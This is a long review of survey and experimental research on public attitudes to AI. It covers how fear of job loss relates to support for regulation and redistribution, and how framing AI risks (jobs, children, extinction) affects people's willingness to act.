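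Vulnerability does seem to affect which uses of AI people worry about. Among Black respondents, 57 percent were concerned about facial recognition in policing, compared with 39 percent of the public. Their concern is reasonable, given evidence that the technology can be biased against ethnic minorities. People on low incomes were more concerned than those on high incomes about all eight uses in the survey, including deciding who is eligible for welfare and who is likely to repay a loan. These group comparisons do not show that the concerned individuals are the ones who want new laws.

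The question about comfort is also an imperfect measure of support for regulation. Someone who thinks police should never use facial recognition might say that no law would make them comfortable with it, and so seem to support regulation less than someone with milder objections. Someone already comfortable with AI might not choose the option of laws either, but still think that companies should follow rules.

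The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, which ran the survey behind these results, also asked people about harm they had already come across. About two thirds said they had encountered harm from AI at least a few times, most often false information, financial fraud or deepfakes, and 72 percent said laws would make them more comfortable. These totals don't show whether bad experiences create demand for laws, or even whether the two are related. If they were unrelated, about 48 percent of people would still report both (0.67 × 0.72). People who encountered a deepfake also weren't necessarily harmed by it, and someone who spots a fake video may feel less vulnerable afterwards.

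### Expected winners and losers at work

Personal stakes should be easiest to see in employment. Green, Grant and colleagues (2025) report in *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations* that 24 percent of British workers expected to lose from AI at work and 10 percent expected to gain. Workers' expectations were related to experts' scores of how exposed each occupation is to AI, but also to education, gender, age and sector of employment. Two people in equally exposed jobs can therefore expect quite different futures, which may be one reason broad occupational groups predict so little.

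The expected winners and losers supported redistribution to a similar degree but differed on immigration and on spending on education and training. If workers wanted insurance mainly because they felt endangered, the expected losers should have supported redistribution more. The similar support fits better with the sociotropic model, in which people who feel secure still want the state to help those who are not. But the two groups could also support redistribution for different reasons, with losers wanting benefits for themselves and winners wanting them for others.

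In *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Lall finds that workers highly exposed to AI tend to expect it to improve their earnings and job prospects by making them more productive. In Western Europe, people in more exposed occupations were less supportive of redistribution, the left and the populist right, and more supportive of the mainstream right.

Lall argues that expected gains can outweigh expected losses. Suppose a translator sees an 80 percent chance that AI will raise her income by $6,000 a year and a 20 percent chance that it will cost her $20,000. On average she expects to be $800 better off (0.8 × 6,000 − 0.2 × 20,000), so higher taxes for redistribution may look like a bad deal. But if she dislikes risk, the 20 percent chance of a large loss might still make her want generous unemployment benefits. The argument is strongest when AI raises incomes without making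 jobs much less secure.

More British workers expect to lose than to gain from AI, while highly exposed workers in Western Europe tend to expect gains. These findings are compatible because the British figures cover all workers, including many whose jobs AI has barely touched and who may know it mainly from the news. An exposure score also measures how much of a job AI could do, not whether the worker will profit. A lawyer whose AI system drafts contracts could bill more clients, or she could lose her job to a colleague who bills more.

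Studies disagree even on which parties exposed workers favour. *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* measures exposure to AI by comparing technologies described in patents with the tasks in each occupation. Using survey data from 26 European countries, it finds that more exposed workers are *more* likely to support radical right parties. Differences in the countries studied and in how exposure is measured may explain the conflict with Lall's result.

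PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* reports that people who are optimistic about AI accept that some jobs will disappear. They tend to support government programmes that help workers adapt, such as retraining, funding for higher education and financial help for people changing industries. Support for such programmes is therefore a poor indicator of whether a person feels threatened by AI. None of these studies of work and politics shows who wants AI companies to test their systems for safety.

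### Why the correlations do not settle the cause

Across the seven countries, the correlation between seeing AI as a risk to society and wanting it regulated was only 0.11. A correlation this small could easily arise without either opinion affecting the other. Suppose a generally anxious temperament correlates at 0.33 with both perceived risk and support for regulation, and nothing else connects the two opinions. They would then correlate at 0.33 × 0.33, or about 0.11. Anxious people would be more worried about AI and more supportive of regulation, but making someone more worried would not change their support for it.

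Distrust of technology companies, another plausible common cause, does not explain the link between fear of AI and support for regulation in Lundgren and Tallberg's data. To explain it, distrust would have to be related to both. People who trusted these companies less did see more risk in AI (the correlation between trust and perceived risk was −0.37), but trust was almost unrelated to support for regulation (0.04). Anxiety could still explain the link, since the survey did not measure it.

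Common causes can also hide a real effect. Educated people supported regulation more in the seven-country survey and expected more benefit from AI in the 2021 American survey. If education makes people less afraid of AI but more favourable to regulation, the simple correlation between fear and support will understate the effect of fear. Statistical controls help with traits that researchers have measured well, but "professional" is a crude measure of a person's exposure, and most of these surveys have no data on savings, debts or the employer's plans.

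Opinions about policy may also influence what people say they fear. In the German network, 60 percent of people who thought the EU rules were not strict enough strongly feared that AI would become uncontrollable, compared with 29 percent of those who thought the rules appropriate. The network's arrow points from fear to opinion of the rules, but the percentages could be the same if people who favour strict regulation of business adopt the fears that justify it. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues likewise assume that expected benefits influence support, and they acknowledge that models with different assumptions could fit their data equally well.

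The order of the questions may strengthen the link between expecting harm from AI and choosing safety over innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg asked people whether AI in an area such as policing would help or harm them immediately before asking them to choose between safety and innovation in that area. Respondents who have just predicted harm may choose safety partly to be consistent. Without the first question, those asked about policing might have thought about crime instead of how AI would affect them.

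Lundgren and Tallberg describe perceptions of risk and personal relevance as an "important mechanism" behind people's preferences. Their experiment cannot establish this, because it randomly varied the proposals but not people's fears. Following the same people over time would show whether workers who become more afraid for their jobs later become more favourable to regulation. But the same layoffs or news reports could have caused both changes, so some researchers instead try to make a randomly chosen group feel more threatened.

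## Experiments that make people feel more or less threatened

Researchers have tried to make people more worried about AI with job-loss forecasts, news stories and an invented politician's speech, and less worried with research findings. These treatments often change what people expect for the country but seldom what they expect for themselves. Most have a small effect or no detectable effect on policy views. The clearest exception is an experiment that told workers how others in their occupation rated their chances of losing their jobs.

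### Early experiments on automation

In three experiments that the political scientist Baobao Zhang published in 2019, making people more aware of automation neither reduced their opposition to globalization nor increased their support for policies to prepare workers, according to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. The information did change some beliefs. In Ladreit's *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (2022), people who learned their own chances of losing a job to automation formed a more accurate view of the threat to American jobs but kept the same views on redistribution, immigration and trade.

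Ladreit's own experiment used a story instead of a statistic. The 2,977 American participants read a short newspaper-style article about a food manufacturer laying off workers, but only some versions said that machines would replace the workers. Readers of those versions became more worried about American jobs in general but not about their own occupations. They were no more supportive than other readers of retraining, financial help for the unemployed, or taxing and regulating firms, and they were more likely to think that firms were justified in automating. Because the control group also read about layoffs, the experiment measures only the effect of saying that machines caused them. A story about layoffs might increase support for government help whatever the cause.

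Golin and Rauh (2023), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, got a different result with a more personal treatment. They asked about 4,300 American workers how likely they were to lose their jobs to automation, robots or AI within ten years, and the average answer was 35 percent. A random half then saw the average answer workers in their occupation had given in a 2020 survey. An earlier version of the paper (Golin and Rauh, 2022) shows how the screen compared this figure with the worker's own estimate, with bad news in red and good news in green.

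Bad news made workers want more redistribution. Workers who saw a figure at least 50 points above their own estimate wanted average income tax rates about 4 percentage points higher than comparable workers who saw no figure. The monthly basic income they favoured was 77 log points higher, which would mean slightly more than double if everyone's answer had grown by the same proportion. However, Golin and Rauh added 1 to each amount before taking the logarithm to include people who wanted no basic income, which gives those people a large influence on the result. If one worker in eight had moved from zero to $500 a month and nobody else had changed, the average logarithm would have risen by about the same amount (6.2 ÷ 8 ≈ 0.78). Good news had no clear effect on how much redistribution workers wanted, though very good news reduced their support for spending on retraining and income support.

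It is tempting to conclude that Zhang's information was too general and Golin and Rauh's was personal enough to matter. But Haslberger and colleagues note that Zhang, too, gave some people information about their own jobs. A more important difference may be that Golin and Rauh used each worker's earlier estimate to separate bad news from good. About 55 percent of the informed workers received bad news, and the figures they all saw were on average only 2.4 points above their own estimates. The regression therefore implies that informing workers raised their score on an index of support for redistribution by only

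0.059 + 0.221 × 0.024 ≈ 0.06 standard deviations

on average. Researchers who had simply compared informed with uninformed workers would have found almost nothing. Golin and Rauh also asked for amounts, such as a preferred tax rate, which can register small changes that a question about supporting or opposing a policy would miss.

Their experiment still does not show how strongly fear affects political views, because they did not ask workers to estimate their own risk again after seeing the figure. In the same data, workers who were certain they would lose their jobs scored 0.87 standard deviations higher on the redistribution index than otherwise similar workers who saw no risk. Seeing a figure 100 points above one's own estimate raised the score by 0.22, about a quarter as much. Workers may have moved their estimates only a quarter of the way towards the figure, in which case fear could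 explain the whole correlation with support for redistribution. Or they may have believed the figure completely, in which case most of the correlation has some other cause. Although workers were chosen at random to see a figure, those who received bad news were mainly those who had been confident about their jobs to begin with.

### Warnings about AI and jobs

UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarizes a later experiment by Baobao Zhang and Anil Menon about how soon AI might replace workers. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups each read that experts expected AI to threaten jobs in a wide range of professions by a given year (2026, 2030 or 2060), and the fourth read no forecast. Taken together, the forecasts made people more concerned about technological unemployment but did not change their support for a universal basic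 income, limits on automation or funding for retraining. Earlier dates generally caused no more concern than later ones.

UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) is inconsistent about how the forecast's date affected people. One passage reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but another reports that only the 2060 forecast clearly increased worry about losing jobs, perhaps because it seemed more credible. These results are weak evidence that the date matters. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and chance could easily produce a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups. Even if the 2030 and 2060 forecasts had the same effect, the result for 2060 could therefore be statistically significant while the result for 2030 narrowly missed significance.

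Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, came closer to testing the payroll clerk's reasoning, because they measured support for AI regulation and varied whose jobs were described as in danger. Some participants read about how technology would affect routine, repetitive work, others read about white-collar, cognitive work, and a comparison group read neither. If self-interest matters, people should react most strongly to news about their own type of job. The average effects were modest, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly to the news about AI, as Heinrich and Witko had predicted.

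Knowing about technology may help people see how regulation could protect their jobs, which is one of the steps from fear to support. It may also help them understand the article. People who know about technology also differ from others in education and occupation, so their knowledge may not be what made them responsive.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, found no such difference between people who knew more and less about AI. In October and early November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an invented politician's speech warning that automation and AI would reduce jobs and worsen working conditions, and promising to protect workers. Others read an optimistic speech, a balanced one or none. Among those who read no speech, 64 percent thought politicians should intervene on automation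 and AI. The pessimistic speech raised this by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

The pessimistic speech had this effect without making people think they were more likely to lose their own jobs. If anything, all three speeches made people slightly more hopeful about their own prospects. Battiston and colleagues take this as evidence of sociotropic concern. That is plausible, since readers of the pessimistic speech were 12 points more likely to mention job losses when arguing about whether politicians should act. However, the speech promised government action as well as describing a danger, and the promise may have persuaded some readers. Participants also estimated their own risk only at the end of the survey, when a brief increase in fear could have faded.

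When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining differences in policy views between the groups. The pessimistic speech had initially raised support for intervention by about 11 points in Italy and 6 in the United States, but by less than 3 in Germany, where the increase could be due to chance.

A demonstration of AI may affect workers more than a speech. Battiston and colleagues describe an unpublished 2025 experiment in which Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of a language model performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. For a clerk, this would be like watching AI process a timesheet, which is harder to dismiss as irrelevant to their own job than a labour market forecast. The videos changed workers' support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

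### Using AI instead of reading about it

Haslberger and colleagues had people use AI themselves. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts. Each participant did three short tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a complicated text. The researchers encouraged 504 randomly chosen participants to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

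On average, using ChatGPT did not make people think they were more likely to lose their jobs, either to AI or to someone with better technological skills. It made them 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial, both in general and to people like themselves. They were also 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some of its uses. But they were more likely to think the government should ensure training for everyone who wants it. Their support for guaranteed jobs and for a reasonable standard of living for the unemployed also seemed to rise, though these differences were only borderline significant.

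Haslberger and colleagues conclude that the ChatGPT users felt safe themselves but wanted the state to help other people. Some of their results for subgroups fit the insurance theory better. Among people without a university degree, the share who thought they were likely to lose their job to someone with better technological skills was 6 percent in the control group and 14 percent among ChatGPT users. The effects on social policy views were also strongest in this group. Among women, the share fell from 13 to 7 percent and support for helping the unemployed also fell, while both rose among men.

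But fear of job loss can hardly explain the whole change. The share of men who thought this kind of job loss likely rose only from 8 to 10 percent, while men's average support for helping the unemployed rose by about 0.3 on a five-point scale. If only the newly worried 2 percent had changed their minds, each would have had to move 15 points, which is impossible. Many other men may have become a little more worried without calling job loss likely, or they may have been thinking of other people. The subgroups are also small, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

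At the end of the survey, participants wrote in their own words what mattered most in dealing with AI's effects on the labour market. Haslberger and colleagues removed 38 answers that ChatGPT had probably written, all but one from the group encouraged to use it. They then used a statistical model to sort the wording of the remaining 1,003 answers into three themes. The limitations of current AI accounted for 42 percent of the content, retraining and income support for 33 percent, and ethics and safety for 25 percent.

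People who had used ChatGPT wrote more about AI's limitations and less about retraining and income support, but both changes were little more than 1 percentage point. They fit poorly with the sociotropic explanation, because people who had become more concerned about displaced workers should have written more about helping them. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that users supported such help but thought fewer people would need it. The amount people wrote about ethics and safety did not change.

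ChatGPT was less than eight months old at the time, and most participants used it rarely or never. Haslberger and colleagues acknowledge in *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (University of St.Gallen, 2025) that more people may feel at risk as AI becomes more powerful and companies use it more widely. The same experiment might be much less reassuring with a system that could do most of a participant's job.

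### When reassurance works and policy views do not follow

If fear increases support for government action, reducing fear should reduce that support. *The End of Work is Near, Isn't It?* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2022) tested this with 5,147 people of working age in the United States and Germany in early 2019. More than half expected automation to increase unemployment, but fewer than 30 percent were concerned about becoming unemployed themselves. A randomly selected group read about a study of several countries that found robots did not significantly reduce overall employment. This lowered their fear of rising unemployment by about 0.15 standard deviations.

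The effect on policy views depended on what people believed beforehand. Optimists wanted less government intervention after reading about the study. People with neutral expectations wanted more, though the change was somewhat smaller. Pessimists' fear of rising unemployment fell the most, but their policy views did not change.

The pessimists' reaction is hard to explain if they wanted intervention mainly because they feared mass unemployment. Their support may have come from their political ideology, trust and general economic beliefs, which reading about one study would not change. Arntz and colleagues found that these strongly predicted people's attitudes to technological change. The pessimists may also have still felt personally endangered. The information affected worries about people's own prospects mainly among those who had been less pessimistic, so many pessimists may have come to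 expect less unemployment in the country but no less danger to themselves.

A different group read that robots had reduced the share of work done by low-skilled workers. Reading this had little effect, probably because it was not new to them. About 90 percent of people already expected automation to affect workers unequally, and a majority thought low-skilled workers would suffer most.

### From worry to action

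A threat may also make people less willing to take part in politics. AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a ‘job killer’ negatively influences attitudes toward democracy* describes a 2026 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, in which Armin Granulo, Andreas Raff and Christoph Fuchs analysed survey answers from more than 37,000 people in 38 European countries. People who thought AI was destroying jobs were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged.

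To test whether believing that AI will replace workers causes dissatisfaction with democracy, researchers showed people in Britain and the United States either a future in which AI replaced human labour or one in which it created jobs. Those who read about replacement reported less trust in democratic institutions and less willingness to engage politically with AI. The experiment compared the two scenarios with each other, so some of the difference may have arisen because the hopeful one raised trust. Even so, the result casts doubt on the expectation that frightened workers will campaign for safety measures. People who have lost trust in democratic institutions may also doubt that those institutions would enforce a law on AI.

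Other experiments had similar results for conventional politics. In the study by Battiston and colleagues, 45 percent of people who had read no speech said they would sign an online petition about AI and automation. The pessimistic speech did not raise this share, while the optimistic and balanced speeches each lowered it by about 3 percentage points. Across the whole sample, about 3 percent actually signed a petition. Golin and Rauh found that workers who received worse news about their occupation were more likely to say they would not vote in the next presidential election.

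But very bad news also made Golin and Rauh's workers about 9 percentage points more likely to say they would join a union or stay in one. It did not make them more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation, though the ethic of self-reliance would suggest that it should. Perhaps they thought that a union could protect their own jobs but that a vote for president would make no difference.

People seem to react more strongly when they can respond through their decisions at work. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2026) showed videos to 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain. Managers who learned about AI's potential to displace workers became less inclined to adopt or recommend it, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, a larger effect than most of these experiments have had on policy views. The managers may have been protecting their staff or themselves, but they also planned to employ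 somewhat fewer people, which would be surprising if they only wanted to save jobs.

In the survey experiment in *Labor as Capital*, workers read that employers might use data from workplace surveillance to train AI models. They became less willing to document their work and more likely to say they would evade monitoring. They also strongly supported individual ownership of work data, a policy that directly addresses the threat they had read about. Like the managers, these workers only stated their intentions, and some might behave differently with a supervisor watching.

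### Why most effects on policy views are small

One reason is that few of the treatments made people feel personally threatened. Ladreit's article and the speech that Battiston and colleagues used did not make readers more worried about their own jobs, which is what the impersonal impact hypothesis predicts for information about society. So these experiments are poor tests of personal fear. Another reason is that some participants pay little attention. When Battiston and colleagues left out people who made three or more mistakes on questions about the speeches, the effects roughly doubled, though attentive readers may also be more persuadable for other reasons.

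Many people also support the policies already, which leaves less room for support to rise. In Ladreit's control group, about three quarters favoured retraining programmes and financial help for displaced workers. The problem is worse for AI safety measures. If a warning persuaded one in ten non-supporters, support would rise from 64 to 67.6 percent, or from 86 to 87.4 percent. Researchers would need about 9,000 people in each group to detect the smaller increase reliably. But high initial support cannot explain why so few people moved towards less popular policies, such as higher taxes on firms.

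The policies people were asked about may also not match the threat. Zhang's early experiments and those by Ladreit and by Golin and Rauh were mainly about welfare, taxes, trade and immigration, while Heinrich and Witko measured support for AI regulation. The experiments below measured support for both welfare policy and restrictions on technology. Haslberger and colleagues describe the Spanish experiment, which is by Gallego and colleagues (2022).

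| Experiment | Welfare and training | Restrictions on technology |
|---|---|---|
| Gallego and colleagues: information about technological risks | No increase in support for compensation | More support for slowing technological change |
| Anelli and colleagues: videos of AI doing workers' own tasks | No change in support for redistribution | Changed support for AI regulation and an automation tax |
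| Menon and Zhang: forecasts of job loss | No change | No change in support for limits on automation |
| Battiston and colleagues: pessimistic speech | Slightly more support, as after an optimistic speech | Slightly more support for constraints on big technology companies, as after an optimistic speech |
| Haslberger and colleagues: using ChatGPT | More support | Less support for government limits on AI |

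The Spanish results suggest that people who feel threatened by technology would rather slow it down than receive compensation afterwards. Ladreit mentions an American experiment by Wu with a similar result, in which a story about automation increased demand for restrictions on companies' use of new technology but had no average effect on views about trade and immigration. But Menon and Zhang's forecasts did not increase support for limits on automation, and Golin and Rauh's bad news did increase support for taxes and transfers. A better match between threat and policy may therefore explain some of these results, but not all of them.

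These studies also show little about support for specific safety measures, because most of their questions about regulation are too general. For example, Battiston and colleagues grouped stronger rules on AI and social media with breaking up large technology companies.

Finally, fear may have little effect on policy views. The experiments are compatible with this, but they do not establish it, because even a real effect would often be too small to detect. Suppose the correlation of 0.11 that Lundgren and Tallberg found between seeing AI as a risk to society and wanting it regulated is entirely causal, and a warning increases perceived risk by 0.15 standard deviations, about as much as Arntz and colleagues reduced fear of unemployment. Support for regulation would then rise by

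0.15 × 0.11 ≈ 0.017 standard deviations,

or less than 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. An experiment the size of Menon and Zhang's could not reliably detect an effect even five times as large.

The relationship between fear for one's own job and support for redistribution was much stronger in Golin and Rauh's data, but an experiment using a typical warning could still fail to detect it. If a warning raised workers' estimates of their own risk by 10 percentage points and the whole correlation were causal, their support for redistribution would rise by about 0.09 standard deviations. So the experiments and the surveys conflict less than they seem to. The experiments show that a few minutes of reading rarely changes policy views much, but they don't show what would happen if people became far more afraid for themselves.

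Two newer experiments use more personal treatments, though neither has published results. *The Microfoundations of Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI*, a paper for a conference in April 2026, tests whether correcting people's beliefs about the risk that their own jobs will be automated changes their economic anxiety and support for public policies. Haslberger's *How Do People Reason about Social Protection in the Age of AI?* describes an experiment with 3,000 people in the United States and 3,000 in Germany. It compares videos of expert predictions with simulated encounters in which AI is the participant's co-worker or competitor.

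## Experiments on how AI risk is described

Many of the experiments on job loss compared people who read a warning with people who read none. Campaigners who want AI regulated must instead choose between warning about nearby harms, such as lost jobs and dangerous chatbots, and warning about catastrophe. In experiments that compare the two, warnings about nearby harms are mostly more effective. But these harms often affect people other than the reader, and warnings about extinction also raise concern.

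### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

In 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already causing harm. Critics argue that extinction warnings draw attention away from biased decisions, deepfake pornography and false information, and that this suits technology companies. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether the warnings have this distracting effect in three preregistered experiments between February and June 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were in Britain and the rest in the United States.

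Except for a control group, which read nothing, each participant read five headlines on a single theme, with a few lines of text under each. The theme was AI's threat to humanity, its current harm to society, or its benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how significant each would be if it happened.

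The table shows how the extinction headlines changed average ratings compared with the control group. The researchers tested many hypotheses, so the label "could be chance" is based on results adjusted for the number of tests.

| Rating | First test | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 (could be chance) |
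| Significance of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (could be chance) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 (could be chance) | +0.07 (could be chance) |

If extinction warnings distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only one rating fell, and it did not fall again in the repeat experiment. The average drop across the two results was about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, small enough to be due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi therefore reject the claim that the warnings distract people.

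This is good evidence about what individual readers think. But the critics also worry that attention and money are limited, so a legislator who spends time on extinction has less time for biased lending. An experiment on newspaper readers cannot test this, because a reader can rate both dangers 9 out of 10 without having to choose between them.

Gilardi says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that respondents were "much more worried" about present risks than about future catastrophes. The ratings support this less strongly. Participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms and more likely to do so, as expected given that many of these harms have already happened. But someone who considers biased hiring certain and extinction a 5 percent risk may still worry more about extinction. Oddly, participants rated the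 two kinds of harm as about equally significant if they occurred. They may have found it hard to judge how bad extinction would be without also considering how likely it was.

### Eighteen messages compared

Trippenbach and colleagues asked Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. On October 20 and 21, 2025, 1,063 people saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. The survey tested three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

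A simple way to score a message is to take the number of times people chose it as most compelling, subtract the number of times they chose it as least compelling, and divide the result by the number of times they saw it.

| Message about | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 15 | +0.25 |
| Children | 35 | 15 | +0.20 |
| Weapons | 15 | 30 | −0.15 |
| Extinction | 10 | 40 | −0.30 |

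In the real test, the themes of jobs and children scored highest, weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, but it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The messages about jobs and children appealed most to people aged 65 and over with adult children, most of whom have neither a career nor a young child to protect. People without children ranked the children theme second. Many respondents were presumably thinking of grandchildren or other people's families rather than of danger to themselves. The results for weapons fit poorly with the idea that people shut out any reminder of mass death.

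Besides terror management theory, Trippenbach and colleagues offer two explanations for why existential risk performed poorly. One is that people underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves feels unrealistic. The other is the *self-reference effect*, people's tendency to remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, which is harder with an AI takeover than with familiar worries about a job or a child. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of either effect for AI. A simpler explanation is that many respondents thought extinction unlikely or could not see how a petition would help.

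The scores are also purely relative. Each round produces one "most" and one "least", so the scores always balance out around zero and some messages must score low, even if every message would persuade people to sign a petition. Existential risk's last place in the ranking therefore cannot establish Trippenbach and colleagues' conclusion that it is "not an effective theme for engaging the public".

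Each theme was also represented by only three messages, so one message could change its average considerably. The average for mental health was low largely because of a message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme would have scored about zero. A better message about extinction might have made a similar difference to that theme's average. Respondents also only chose which message would make them act, and did not have to act.

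Two of the paper's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, one for the campaign agency Blue State and one for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The result suits their recommended strategy of campaigning on everyday harms. However, they also want to prevent AI catastrophes, so they had good reason to find out what persuades people.

The ranking may also be out of date. By September 2026, nearly three quarters of Americans in the Quinnipiac University Poll were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Someone can fear for humanity and still find a message about jobs more compelling, so the poll does not contradict the message test. But it makes it harder to argue that most people cannot grasp the subject.

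### Tests that measure a change

A better test is to give different people different messages and compare their opinions or behaviour afterwards. Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies social movements, planned experiments with eight groups in its funding proposal *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. In March 2026 it reported a preregistered trial in which 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

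Extinction motivated people least in both the British trial and the American message test. Environmental harm motivated people most in the British trial, whereas jobs did in the American test. Environmental harm has little to do with how AI systems behave, but anger was the only emotion that predicted action, which may explain why it did so well. It is easier to be angry with a company that uses up your town's water than about something that has not happened.

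Even so, a future danger can be made vivid. In an experiment led by Tabi Ward and described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about a danger such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots or chemical weapons. Some versions followed one victim, while others gave statistics. Every story raised concern, but those about one victim raised it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The most compelling story was about a person killed or injured by a nerve agent that AI had designed. It was set in the future, whereas the other stories about victims came from news reports. A writer could also describe an individual victim of extinction.

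In a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Roniger tested whether the tone of a message about existential risk affects how people respond to it. The 1,200 American participants were either in a control group or read a fearful, hopeful or mixed message. The fearful message raised perceived risk most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. All three messages increased support for regulation, the hopeful one most, partly by convincing people that regulation could work.

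As protection motivation theory predicts, fear increased support, but people also needed to believe the remedy would work. The experiment is unusual among those on AI because its messages were about extinction and its outcomes included support for a specific safety measure. It is only one study, and Roniger is reluctant to base firm recommendations on it.

### A "Doomsday" packet and an evening at Harvard

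Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, surveyed 815 Americans about AI before and after they read a packet of articles. Most packets explained language models or recommendation systems, either in humanlike terms, such as how models "think", or in more mechanical terms. The choice of terms made little or no difference to readers' opinions.

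To check that reading could change opinions, the researchers gave 97 of the participants a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major harms. One passage compared the power of AI to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, readers took a less positive view of AI's impact on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence was very strong for the first change and strong for the second. The answers about testing were about 37 times more probable if confidence had changed than if it had not.

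Readers hardly changed their views on whether AI will replace human workers or on how far users and developers are to blame for harm. The evidence was inconclusive on whether reading about catastrophe changed their views on whether humans might lose control of AI.

The number 37 makes the finding on safety testing look more secure than it is. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and every participant answered the same set first. If the second set raised more doubt, confidence would have fallen whatever people read. The question about society does not have this problem, because it was the same both times.

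If the packet did reduce confidence in testing, campaigners have reason to be careful, because a message that frightens people but also persuades them that tests don't work might not increase their support for mandatory testing.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at an hour-long event at Harvard University on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put common questions and counterarguments to him, and the audience also asked questions. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming little was done to restrain AI companies.

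Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, 61 percent gave the same answer both times, and the average estimate rose from about 51 to 57 percent. The median answer went from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, which makes the change look larger than it was. Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 percent.

People who knew less about the subject changed their minds more. Of the 15 who had previously heard a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have gained more from the counterarguments, but two people are too few to show a pattern.

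The survey had no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of hearing a persuasive speaker in person and then answering the same questions again. The audience was also unusual. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their median estimate beforehand was about ten times the 5 percent that AI researchers gave in a similar 2023 survey. Only about half of the roughly 180 people present completed both surveys. The event shows that some newcomers will listen to an hour of argument about extinction and leave more worried, but not how many people would.

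### "Your income" or "economies everywhere"

Campaigners can make a danger feel more personal by describing what will happen to everyone than by addressing readers directly. The University of Florida's *How the Perceived Economic Risk of Workplace AI Affects Sharing* summarizes a 2022 study by Alex Kirkpatrick, Jay Hmielowski and Amanda Boyd. Some participants read that AI would affect "your income" and others that it would affect "economies everywhere". The second group found AI more personally relevant.

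One possible reason is that readers can check a claim about their own income against what they know about their work. A nurse who reads that AI threatens her pay may dismiss the claim based on her experience on the ward, but she cannot rule out damage to the wider economy as easily.

The result does not refute the impersonal impact hypothesis, because an issue can feel relevant to people who expect no harm from it. Participants who found AI more relevant also saw greater economic risks, and those who saw greater risks were more willing to share the story. Both links are correlations, because the researchers randomized only which version of the story participants read. People who already worried about AI may have found either version relevant. Sharing an article is also very different from supporting a law.

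### Whether to lead with extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues still want campaigners to keep catastrophe in mind, and they expect laws that respond to everyday harms to help prevent larger ones. For instance, outrage over suicides linked to chatbots could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, which would also be useful against more dangerous systems. They compare this with environmental policy, where separate concerns about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually became one agenda. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* similarly credits the climate movement with making a global problem tangible by linking it to traffic pollution.

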